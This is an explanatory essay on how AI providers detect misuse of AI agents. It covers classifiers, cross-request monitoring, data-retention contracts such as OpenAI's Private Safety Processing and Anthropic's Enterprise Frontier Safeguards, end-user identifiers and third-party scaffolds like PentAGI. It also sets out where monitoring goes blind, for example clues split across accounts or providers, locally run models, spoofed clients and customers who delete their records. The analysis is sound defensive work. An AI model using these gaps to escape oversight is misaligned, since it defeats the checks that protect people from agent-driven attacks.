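# What AI Companies Cannot See of the Misuse of AI Agents

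## What a provider sees when an agent runs on its model

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. People use agents to write and repair software, search the web, sort email and operate other programs, and some use them to do harm. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include espionage against Ukrainian and other European governments, mass theft of customer records for extortion, and a network of fake dating apps.

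AI companies find such misuse largely by examining the traffic that reaches their own models, so what they can detect depends on what that traffic contains. Misuse is harder to detect with agents than with chatbots, because much of what an agent does happens on a computer the AI company does not run.

A model's developer trains it, and its provider runs it and answers requests to it. The two are often the same company, but sometimes the provider is a cloud company such as Amazon. The scaffold is the software around the model that runs the loop, holds the memory and executes the tools. Telemetry is whatever a provider records or computes about the use of its models, including text, account data, timing and the results of automatic checks. Misuse means use by people with harmful aims, so it does not include an agent going wrong on an honest user's task.

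### A bug fix in three requests

Suppose a programmer asks Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI, to fix a calendar program that crashes on February 29. The code is in a folder on the programmer's laptop. Codex CLI is a scaffold and runs on the laptop, while the model runs on OpenAI's servers. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), describes what passes between the scaffold and the model. Based on that description, a job like this one would go roughly as follows.

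Codex first builds a request containing general instructions for the model, a list of tools with descriptions, the agent's folder write permissions and network access, the path of the current folder, and the programmer's own sentence. One of the tools is a shell, which runs typed commands on the laptop. The provider can read all of this, including the folder path, which in Bolin's example contains Bolin's user name. The request also carries a credential that ties it to an account. The provider cannot yet read the calendar program, because Codex has not sent any of it.

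The model answers with a tool call, a short structured text that names the shell tool and a command, here one that prints the file with the date code. Codex then runs the command on the laptop. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same arrangement for Claude, saying that the model "never runs anything on its own". The provider knows what the command was, because the model on its servers produced it, but cannot see the command run.

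Codex then sends a second request containing the first request, the tool call and the command's output. The provider can now read the date code, but not the other files in the folder or anything else on the laptop. This time the model returns two calls, one to change a line of the code and one to run the program's tests. Codex carries out both on the laptop and sends the results in a third request, such as a line reporting that 14 tests passed. The model replies with a closing message instead of another tool call, and the loop ends. The provider will not learn whether the programmer releases the repaired program or deletes it.

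Because each request repeats the history, the last request in a short session contains nearly all of it. A provider that kept only that request could read the job from the beginning. In a long job, an agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and a model can take in only so much text at once, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute once it passes a certain length.

### What never comes back

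In a bug fix these gaps hardly matter. They matter a good deal more when the agent is breaking into somebody's network.

The provider knows only what the scaffold reports about events on the user's machine. If a command starts a script that does twenty things and prints "done", the only output the provider sees is "done". Anthropic explains that Claude receives the customer's description of a tool and the result the tool returns, but not the code behind it. When a command contains a network address, the provider can't tell from the text alone whether the machine there belongs to a stranger, to a client who hired the user to test its defenses, or to a training exercise.

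Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) illustrates the extent of this uncertainty. The company took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests, and had Claude score each one for risk on a scale from 1 to 10. One of the riskiest groups, with an average score of 6.0, consisted of calls that built backdoors for stealing access keys and disguised them as ordinary software features. Yet Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were tests rather than attacks. It also could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered ever took place.

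A provider sees more when it runs the tools itself. Anthropic's servers carry out web searches, page fetches and some code for customers who turn those features on. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can also run in the cloud on virtual machines that Anthropic manages, where a proxy logs all outbound traffic, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. On a user's own computer, Claude Code sends Anthropic prompts and outputs, plus some performance metrics that contain no code or file paths and that the user can turn off. But tools that customers define and run themselves account for the vast majority of Claude's tool traffic, so Anthropic usually sees less than it would if it ran the tools.

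### Accounts, addresses and timing

Besides the text, a provider also collects details about the account and its connection. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists names, email addresses, phone numbers and payment information. An archived version of the policy also covers the type of device, the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and the location inferred from that address. OpenAI's policy, as preserved by the tracking service ConductAtlas, includes the date and time of each request. These details can link accounts whose texts have nothing in common, for instance when two accounts share a payment card. However, they describe the account holder, who may not be the person using the account.

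As of February 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to group independent API requests into sessions of one agent. It could do so for Claude Code, where it makes the scaffold as well as the model. An agent's requests repeat their own history, but this helps link them only within a single thread. A customer's scaffold may divide a job among several agents, each with its own history, and the provider does not see the plan that connects them.

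### From traffic to a ban

Detection takes several steps. Traffic reaches the provider, software screens it, and the provider keeps records and links them. After activity is flagged, an investigator confirms the misuse and the provider bans the account.

Screening checks a request while the model is still answering it. It relies on classifiers, programs that judge whether a text appears to break a particular rule. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once, each a Claude model instructed or trained to detect one type of harm. When a classifier detects a likely violation, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer. OpenAI can hold back the answer to a suspicious user until a further check finishes, and send nothing if the answer fails it.

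A classifier of this kind judges one exchange at a time, so it can miss misuse that doesn't show in any single exchange. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. The provider can tell which only from the pattern over many requests.

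Sumers and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, built a two-stage method for finding such patterns. A model first condenses each exchange, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), into a summary of a few hundred. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, with a harm grade and references to the exchanges behind it. A human reviewer who finds the report worrying opens those exchanges and a random sample of others. Confirmed violations lead to warnings or bans. The method also detected attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although this was not on its list of harms.

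Staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals and rated 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 percent complete enough, to judge harm by. Those figures measure how faithful the summaries are, not the share of misuse that the method catches, which would require knowing about the misuse it missed.

Reviewing many exchanges together can also show that flagged conversations were harmless. Anthropic's classifier for nuclear weapons topics flagged some conversations that the company's system, after reviewing several of them together, recognized as harmless discussions of current events.

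By 2026 both companies said they needed this wider view for their most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes an attack in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Any single variation may look like an isolated question. Anthropic adds that it can detect espionage and extortion campaigns only when its classifiers can examine many requests together. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes a similar argument about people who coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research.

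### Records, flags and investigators

All such analysis needs records. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier results. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. It holds account, usage and billing information separately, as "system data".

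Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a similar limit for API customers, whose inputs and outputs the company deletes within 30 days. But if its classifiers flag a chat as a violation, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a stricter default, under which the company retains conversation content only for its most capable models. On either account, if a victim reports an intrusion six weeks after it happened, exchanges that no classifier flagged will probably be gone.

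When an organization's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly score as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a time limit, usually seven days, it cuts off access. For suspected hacking, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* allows the company to suspend access before it finishes a review. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards will occasionally catch legitimate security research, and customers can appeal.

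Anthropic's human reviewers can open the conversations it retains from its most capable models only under controlled conditions, such as after an automated flag, and a log records every access. A dedicated team investigates real-world misuse. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, its investigators work out what the actor was doing and how, and identify who is behind the activity where the evidence allows. They ban the accounts involved, use the findings to improve the classifiers, and share them with governments, partners and the public when relevant.

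The team's leads come from Anthropic's detection tools, the staff who enforce its rules, intelligence partners and public information. Some leads come from comparing an account with typical use and noticing a sudden spike. Anthropic's staff also monitor social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums, and in 2025 Anthropic reported paying outside firms to search black markets and other sources for leaked credentials and for jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. A provider can therefore learn of misuse that its classifiers missed, but to ban anyone it still has to match the tip to an account in its own records. Anthropic's list does not give the share of leads from each source, so it does not show how much detection depends on outside help.

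A ban also does not undo what the agent has done. Anthropic banned accounts associated with suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, but the operators had already taken more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider.

A provider's view of an agent's activity can be incomplete or missing for several reasons. When someone runs a downloaded model on hardware they own or rent, no traffic reaches a provider. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider can screen requests as they arrive but normally has no text to review later. When users reach the model through another company's agent software, the provider may see only that company's account. Activity on a stolen key appears under the rightful owner's name, and a reseller can mix many buyers' requests in its own accounts. An operation, meaning one connected effort by one actor,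 may also use several providers, so that each sees only a part, which can look harmless by itself.

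## Contracts under which the provider keeps no record

Under a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, a provider does not keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing a request. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but the provider cannot go back later and compare it with others.

OpenAI grants zero data retention (ZDR) only to customers it has approved, and offers them a looser alternative called Modified Abuse Monitoring. Both keep the customer's text out of OpenAI's 30-day abuse-monitoring logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring still allows storage by features that need it to work, such as saved responses, while ZDR turns storage off for the main interfaces. Some features can store text even under ZDR, and a file uploaded through the files interface may stay on OpenAI's servers until someone deletes it. Under either arrangement, OpenAI keeps images that its scanner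 flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report.

A company's activity can go unlogged even if the company never asked for secrecy. For example, OpenAI requires one of the two arrangements from customers who want it to store their data in Australia, Canada, Japan and several other countries.

Under a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, the provider still has account details, billing records and usage statistics. OpenAI may also be free to keep classifier results, since it promises only to leave customer content out of the logs. OpenAI holds ZDR customers responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its rules.

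Each request an agent sends includes the earlier part of its session, so a classifier can still follow a single session as it develops. But the provider can no longer link separate sessions, such as yesterday's and today's, or those from two employees' accounts. It also normally has no text to check when it receives a tip, even if the tip arrives the next morning.

### What five weak clues are worth

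Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters of a risk that no single conversation reveals. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation the same person asks about remote access or about what security tools can detect. People who defend networks ask all of these questions too, so each one by itself is weak evidence of misuse.

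Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the questions together raise the probability of misuse. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is engaged in misuse, and that a certain kind of question is four times as likely to come from such a user as from an honest one. The odds of misuse start at 1 to 9,999. Each question of that kind multiplies them by 4, so after *n* questions the odds are 4ⁿ to 9,999 and the probability is 4ⁿ / (4ⁿ + 9,999).

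| Clues linked to one user | Odds of misuse | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 9,999 | 0.04% |
| 2 | 16 to 9,999 | 0.16% |
| 3 | 64 to 9,999 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 256 to 9,999 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1,024 to 9,999 | 9.3% |

Suppose that 100 of a provider's million users are malicious, and that 80 percent of them ask a given question, compared with 20 percent of honest users. If the provider investigated everyone who asked it, it would have about 200,000 people to look into, 80 of them malicious. If there are five such questions and the provider can see who has asked all five, the list shrinks to about 353 people, 33 of them malicious. An investigations team could work through that many, but a provider that screens requests one at a time can't narrow the list this way.

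This calculation assumes that the clues are independent once we know whether the user is honest, so that an honest user who asks one of the questions is no more likely than any other honest user to ask the rest. In practice, a security tester who asks about software weaknesses will very probably ask about remote access too, because both belong to the job. If everyone who asked one question asked all five, the five clues would be worth no more than one and the probability would stay at 0.04 percent. Dependence can also help the provider, if attackers combine topics that honest people rarely combine. The 9 percent therefore illustrates why linking matters but is not an estimate of how well it works.

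Even on these generous assumptions, about ten out of every eleven people on the short list are honest. A 9 percent chance that someone is dishonest might justify a closer look, but hardly a ban. Somebody has to read the conversations to find out which users are honest, and in 2026 the AI companies and their customers argued over who should read them.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of approved partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly against hacking and biological weapons. Under a new condition, Anthropic would retain every prompt and response for both models for 30 days, on every platform that offered them, so that its classifiers could search for misuse spread over many requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data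 Retention*, published the next day, pointed out that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Customers who could not accept this could keep zero retention on older Claude models.

Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company said the rule posed real risks to the business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that customers complained on social media. CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* says Microsoft reportedly told its employees that its lawyers were reviewing the retention terms, which in effect restricted use of Fable 5 inside the company.

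### The case for keeping nothing

Customers had good reasons to want these contracts, since nobody can steal a record that does not exist and no court can order a company to produce it. OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in its copyright lawsuit with the *New York Times*, according to *Private AI Clouds Are the Future of Inference*. The people who had typed those chats had no part in the case.

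Agents make such a record more revealing than a chat log. Over a month, a bank's agents could send the provider much of the bank's software, along with any passwords or customer details in the files. Anthropic later discussed its retention rules with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and with every US bank considered systemically important to the world economy. Thirty days of agent traffic from companies like these, stored in one place, would attract the spies and extortionists that retention is supposed to catch.

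Many of these companies also have legal duties to restrict who sees their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists some of the material they were worried about, including privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports. Their own staff have the training and clearance to read it, but an AI company's reviewers do not. A company that trusts another party to hold its data must also notify all its own customers and rewrite contracts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and industry-specific rules make retention by the provider hard to approve.

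Another argument for keeping no record is that, in the Bayes example, the provider has to store the text of 9,999 innocent users for every one engaged in misuse. Even after it narrows the search, most of the people whose conversations a reviewer opens are innocent, and the provider may keep their text the longest. Anthropic, for example, can hold flagged material for up to two years. It restricts and logs its reviewers' access, but customers have to take much of this on trust. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the team building OpenAI's privacy infrastructure, writes in the abstract of a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that encryption and related techniques can give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that auditors can check them.

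These are strong arguments against letting an AI company hold readable text, but weaker ones against software that searches text kept by the customer and reports only suspected misuse. Both companies eventually built something like this.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI was the first to announce its plans, saying on August 19 that it would keep offering ZDR for its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system that would search for patterns across related interactions, and promised to publish a technical white paper and begin the rollout in September. The Next Web noted that outsiders could not check the design until the paper came out. OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to an appendix of that paper, and the company began a phased rollout on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an analysis of the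 contract terms by the consulting firm Convective.

Convective describes the steps in OpenAI's implementation guide. A classifier checks the request, as it would under ordinary ZDR. If the classifier refers the exchange for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to storage the customer rents from Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and the record's location, but no copy. If the customer has turned on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot open the record.

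Automated systems then examine the stored exchanges together. When they find a risk, OpenAI receives an alert with its category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate in its own systems. OpenAI may use its alert to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff cannot read the exchanges, even flagged ones. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to send OpenAI the relevant material.

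The selection step could lose much of the evidence of misuse. PSP adds memory, but according to Convective it stores only the exchanges that a classifier referred or a sampling rule picked, and a classifier is least likely to refer clues that look harmless. If the system stores half of those clues, the chance that it has all five from the Bayes example is 1 in 32. It will typically have two or three, which leaves the probability of misuse well under 1 percent. OpenAI could reduce the problem by referring exchanges at a much lower level of suspicion than it needs to block them. Convective gives no figure for the sampling rate, so it is hard to judge how much PSP misses.

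OpenAI is also developing a version that stores the text on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. The customer would have to trust the encryption, since the text would no longer be on the customer's own infrastructure.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On September 1 Anthropic announced its own answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers. Since EFS was not ready, the company temporarily returned to ZDR. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with no retention, and Anthropic later extended the offer to Fable 5.2. For these customers, the company had suspended a measure it had called essential weeks earlier. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the arrangement to customers' own internal business applications, though companies that build products on Claude can in some cases offer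 it to their business customers. Real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, for instance in response to misuse.

EFS entered public beta on November 23. It moves data retention to the customer but does not end it, despite the title of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The Stack reported in September that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Metz gives the retention period as 30 days, the same as in June.

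The data goes into the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation, describes encrypted records that can include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, in a protected format that even the customer's staff cannot read directly. On the Claude Platform, Anthropic's own service for developers, EFS covers requests through the main programming interface but does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs more of the agent itself.

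The automated review covers a rolling window of traffic, which seems broader than OpenAI's selection of referred and sampled exchanges. It searches for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the software runs occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. A serious attack could therefore make some progress before the next scan, and the real-time classifiers would have to deal with it until then.

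When the software finds something, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that this contains categories of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Since the team cannot read the stored records directly, it presumably uses the identifiers to find the exchanges in the customer's own logs. A customer that keeps poor logs may struggle to interpret its alerts.

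In September, Anthropic announced that flags "go directly to the customer", whose staff would then handle them, but did not make clear whether Anthropic would learn of them too. According to Turow's account in November, Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the data behind it. In this respect, the two companies' systems now look much alike.

Anthropic and OpenAI were further apart in August. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said then that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case and the vendor to keep the alert (CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). With EFS, Anthropic has largely adopted OpenAI's approach. Gogia also observed that zero retention does not remove the work of investigating, which now falls to the customer.

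### Exceptions, and a further step toward privacy

OpenAI's documentation contains two exceptions that matter for misuse. Under each, OpenAI can declare particular models ineligible for Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring for a particular customer, but it must first notify that customer in writing.

Under the exception called Private Retention, formerly "Eyes Off", OpenAI keeps the customer's text in encrypted logs on infrastructure that it manages. Automated systems can review the logs, but people cannot unless the law requires it. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It can then retain text that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. The retention terms for all other text do not change.

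Safety Retention is the closest thing in these arrangements to an ordinary investigation, but it has two limits. It covers only what the customer does after it begins, since under ZDR there is normally no older text to recover. A customer engaged in misuse will also know from the written notice that OpenAI is suspicious.

OpenAI is testing Private Inference, a product intended to keep prompts and responses hidden from the company even while the model is processing them. It uses confidential computing, in which isolated hardware processes data without exposing it to the company that operates the machines. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a closed alpha test on November 25, with no date for a wider launch, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). Screening would presumably also have to run inside the isolated hardware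 and pass out only its verdict. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* notes that users of such systems must still trust the hardware manufacturer and the abuse monitoring itself, and Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

### When Amazon, Google or Microsoft runs the model

Many companies use Claude through a cloud company they already work with, and who holds the records depends on the product. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the text that must be retained stays with Amazon or Google, according to Anthropic. Claude Platform on AWS works like Anthropic's direct service, and Anthropic handles the retained data.

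EFS follows the same division. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the cloud company runs the safeguards on Bedrock and Google's platform. Turow describes the arrangement as Anthropic's software operated by the cloud service, so Anthropic designs a detector that another company runs on customers' data. Support for Microsoft Foundry, where Microsoft's customers get Claude, was still to come in late November. Under the standard rule, a Foundry customer with ZDR has to open a separate Azure subscription, with retention turned on, to use the most capable models.

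The division leaves each company with only part of the information useful for detecting misuse. Anthropic's investigators know what recent espionage and extortion campaigns looked like, while the cloud company has the customer's account, payment history and other rented computers, any of which might show that something is wrong. If Anthropic bans somebody from its own platform, its records may not show whether the same person also has an account on Bedrock.

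OpenAI's models raise a similar issue on Microsoft's cloud. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* explains that data stored for features such as batch jobs sits in the customer's own section of Azure, where the customer can delete it at any time. This is good for privacy but makes the data unreliable as evidence. PSP and EFS both need records that last 30 days, so OpenAI forbids PSP customers from scheduling earlier deletion.

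### Who would notice

How well the new designs work depends largely on whether the customer is honest, because both make the customer the investigator.

A thief might copy an access key from a hospital and use it to run an agent that breaks into other organizations' networks. Under plain ZDR, the provider might notice a jump in volume or a new location, but it could not compare the thief's requests with the hospital's usual ones. PSP and EFS both improve on this because the hospital receives the alert, wants to stop the thief, and can cancel the key within minutes. EFS is better documented for this case, because Anthropic lists stolen credentials among the things it searches for. Either system could still fail if, for example, nobody at the hospital reads security alerts on a Sunday.

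A rogue employee is harder to catch because they are authorized to use the account. If a trader at a bank uses the bank's agents for fraud, the alert goes to a security team that already watches for insiders and knows what the trader's job involves. That team can probably judge the case better than a reviewer at an AI company. But an employee who belongs to the security team, or who administers the storage, could close the case or delete the records. The provider's own alert offers some protection against this. OpenAI also keeps an index of what it wrote to the customer's storage, so it could in principle notice that a record had disappeared. An embarrassed employer might dismiss the employee quietly, and the provider may then never learn what happened.

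Things are much worse if the customer is a front company for extortionists that has passed the eligibility check. The front company owns the storage and controls the keys. It also receives the full alerts, so it learns which of its activities the system has noticed and can tell the provider that every alert was a false alarm. The provider is the only honest party with any information, and it sees only a category and a severity. OpenAI can act on those alone, and if the alert is strong enough it probably should. But if a typical alert has only a 9 percent chance of being correct, as in the Bayes example, a provider that banned on every alert would cut off about ten honest customers for each dishonest one. Normally a reviewer would read the text to separate them. Here the provider can only ask the customer for the text, and a refusal proves little, because a law firm might refuse as well. Anthropic's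 30-day rule of June, whatever its effect on privacy, would have let a reviewer open the flagged conversations. Without that access, the provider depends more on vetting customers before it grants them these terms, and on real-time classifiers that block the most blatant requests.

Finally, one person might have keys to five different companies and send one of the five revealing questions through each. Each company's storage then holds a single clue, and each scan computes a probability of 0.04 percent and raises no alarm. All five customers may be honest and diligent. Anthropic said it retains data because it needs to correlate it "across time and accounts", and OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that PSP should address. Yet neither company's announcement describes a way to combine evidence from different customers' storage, and separate keys make this difficult. If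 the provider held all the text itself, its software could at least compare the five conversations. Under PSP or EFS, it has the account and connection data for customers it serves directly, which may suggest that one person is using several keys but doesn't reveal what that person is trying to do.

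## Agent software made by other companies

Thousands of people may share a single API key. A company that builds an agent on another company's model and sells it to the public often uses its own key to send every customer's requests to the model's provider. The provider then sees only the company's account and may know nothing about the people who use the product.

Suppose an application has 5,000 honest users, and 20 percent of them ask each of the five questions from the Bayes example. About 1,000 people ask each question, so the application's account is practically certain to show all five, and the provider learns nothing from seeing them. If the provider could separate the users, it would expect only one or two to ask all five by chance (0.2⁵ × 5,000 = 1.6). A malicious user who asked all five would then be one of a handful of people worth investigating.

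Enforcement has the same problem. If one more person joins and uses the application for extortion, the provider can stop that person by cutting off the key, but doing so also cuts off the 5,000 honest users.

### Identifiers for end users

Providers therefore ask developers to attach to each request a label that stands for the person behind it. OpenAI calls this label a safety identifier. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to make it by hashing the user's name or email address, which means converting it into a string of characters that is hard to turn back into the original. Claude's interface has a similar field, which Anthropic says it "may use" to help detect abuse. Anthropic asks customers not to put names, email addresses or phone numbers in it.

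Neither company requires the label. OpenAI describes safety identifiers as "recommended but not required", but gives customers a reason to send them. If OpenAI detects suspicious hacking activity on its most cyber-capable models and the application sends no identifiers, it may suspend the entire organization. If the application does send them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. The same policy applies to ZDR customers. This is a good incentive for a company with many honest users, but a weak one for a front company whose users are all involved in the crime.

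For serious violations, OpenAI can block an identifier from its models, and it currently has no way to unblock one. How well the block works depends on the application's sign-up process, because a person who opens a new account normally gets a new identifier. OpenAI asks application makers to prevent blocked users from returning this way. It could hardly do so itself, since it does not know whether two identifiers share a phone number or a payment card.

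Identifiers can also be missing or wrong, particularly when a request passes through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter is one such gateway, and its *User tracking* warns customers that requests without an identifier share a single identity for the whole account, so a block that one person triggers can affect everybody. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* recommends sending a session number for people who have not signed in. That separates users within a day's traffic, but somebody who returns the next day may look like a new person. Vercel's gateway also cuts identifiers off after 64 characters on one of its interfaces, so the provider could mistake several people for one if an application gave them longer identifiers with the same first 64 characters.

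In *AI Gateway*, a post on Vercel's forum, a customer described a failure in Vercel's gateway. The customer had given the gateway an OpenAI key, but the customer's software produced identifiers longer than 64 characters, which OpenAI rejected. The gateway then resent each request with Vercel's own credential and reported success. If the account is right, OpenAI would have seen the successful requests under Vercel's name rather than the customer's, and the customer's software gave no sign of a problem.

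Even a correct identifier usually identifies a person only within one application. Someone who uses two applications will have two unrelated identifiers, unless both applications hash the same email address in the same way. The provider also has to trust the application maker to assign identifiers honestly.

### Memory and plans outside the model

The scaffold also determines what goes into the model's context, the text the model receives with a request. vxcontrol's *PentAGI* is an open-source system for penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. PentAGI stores all commands and their outputs in a database the user controls. It also keeps a long-term memory of approaches that worked and a graph of how entities, actions and outcomes are related.

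When a new job starts, PentAGI's agents search this memory for similar tasks. A request may then contain a few useful lines from a job run last month, but the provider doesn't necessarily learn whose network that job attacked or which company's model carried it out. In long conversations, PentAGI by default keeps the most recent part, up to about 50 kilobytes, and summarizes older exchanges.

When agent software condenses a conversation into a summary, the provider may already have received the full exchanges. If it kept them, its investigators can look them up. Condensing hides more from the provider under zero retention, or when another company's model handled the earlier steps.

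PentAGI also divides the work, with an orchestrator assigning research, development and execution to separate agents. The research agent's requests could resemble ordinary reading about a software product, while the attack commands appear in a different agent's history. There are innocent reasons to build software this way. For example, vxcontrol recommends extra planning and supervision especially for smaller models, which tend to get stuck in loops. But to reconstruct the job, a provider has to find each agent's requests and put them together.

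### What agent traffic can reveal

However, agent traffic contains much more evidence than an ordinary chat. PentAGI, for example, comes with more than 20 security tools, including nmap, which scans networks, and Metasploit, which runs ready-made attacks. If a request contains nmap commands and a list of open ports on a real machine, the provider can be fairly sure that somebody is probing that machine, whereas someone who asks a chatbot how to scan a network may be a student.

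A provider could also learn to recognize a scaffold such as PentAGI in any account, because installations of the same scaffold tend to send similar instructions and tool lists, at least until a user edits them. An application's usual tools also show what it is for. If a travel-booking agent has tools for booking flights and hotels, a user who gets it to write malware should stand out, even among thousands of others on the same API key.

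This gives providers a good way to tell what kind of work an agent is doing, but a weaker way to tell who has permission to do it. If authorized testers and intruders are equally likely to use PentAGI, seeing it doesn't change the odds that someone is an intruder rather than a tester. The results may contain better clues, such as the name of a government ministry, but ministries also hire testers.

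Tool definitions also help less when the tool is a general-purpose shell like the one in Codex, because its description is much the same whether the agent is repairing a calendar or stealing a database. Detailed traffic makes hacking easier to notice, but the provider may still need the application maker to say who the user is and whether the target's owner gave permission.

### The scaffold does not identify the model

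Even a provider that can recognize every PentAGI request it receives will miss the PentAGI jobs that run on other companies' models. vxcontrol lists more than ten supported providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Amazon Bedrock, as well as gateways such as OpenRouter. PentAGI also supports Ollama, which runs models on the user's own computer, and vxcontrol publishes a guide to running PentAGI with Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. vxcontrol says this lets people use PentAGI in closed networks. According to PentAGI's *LLM providers*, the user must configure at least one of these options before starting.

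A single job can also use several models. vxcontrol suggests using a stronger model for the adviser, an agent that plans and corrects the other agents' work. A provider that supplied only the adviser's model might see plans and requests for help but few of the commands.

Investigators who find PentAGI on an attacker's server know which scaffold the attacker installed, but not yet which model provider to ask for records. If the model ran locally, there is no provider to ask. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) found that 9 of the 30 prominent agents it examined also explicitly let users choose among providers. Nearly all 30 relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, however, so for these products investigators usually have only a few providers to ask.

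A model developer's own software can also send requests to another company's model. Vercel's documentation shows Anthropic's programming library, the code that developers normally use to call Claude, sending a request to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through Vercel's gateway. Users can change the address to which Claude Code sends its requests. If the service at the new address passes them to another company's model, Anthropic receives none of the prompts, even though the user is still running Claude Code.

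Anthropic has tried to detect unusual addresses. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) describes a marker that an independent developer found in Claude Code. The program made nearly invisible changes to the sentence giving the model today's date, depending on the address in use and on whether the computer's clock was set to one of two Chinese time zones. An Anthropic engineer reportedly said that the company launched the marker in March as an experiment against unauthorized resellers and against people who train rival models on Claude's answers. Anthropic removed it after the discovery. Anthropic could see the marker only in requests that eventually reached its servers, so it could not use the marker to count requests that went elsewhere.

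Other software can also pose as Claude Code. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* reports that OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, labeled its requests so that they appeared to come from Claude Code. Its users wanted to run long jobs on a flat-rate Claude subscription, which could cost far less than paying per token. In January 2026 Anthropic tightened its checks, and its filters banned some accounts by mistake. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said that unauthorized scaffolds produced usage patterns Anthropic could not properly diagnose.

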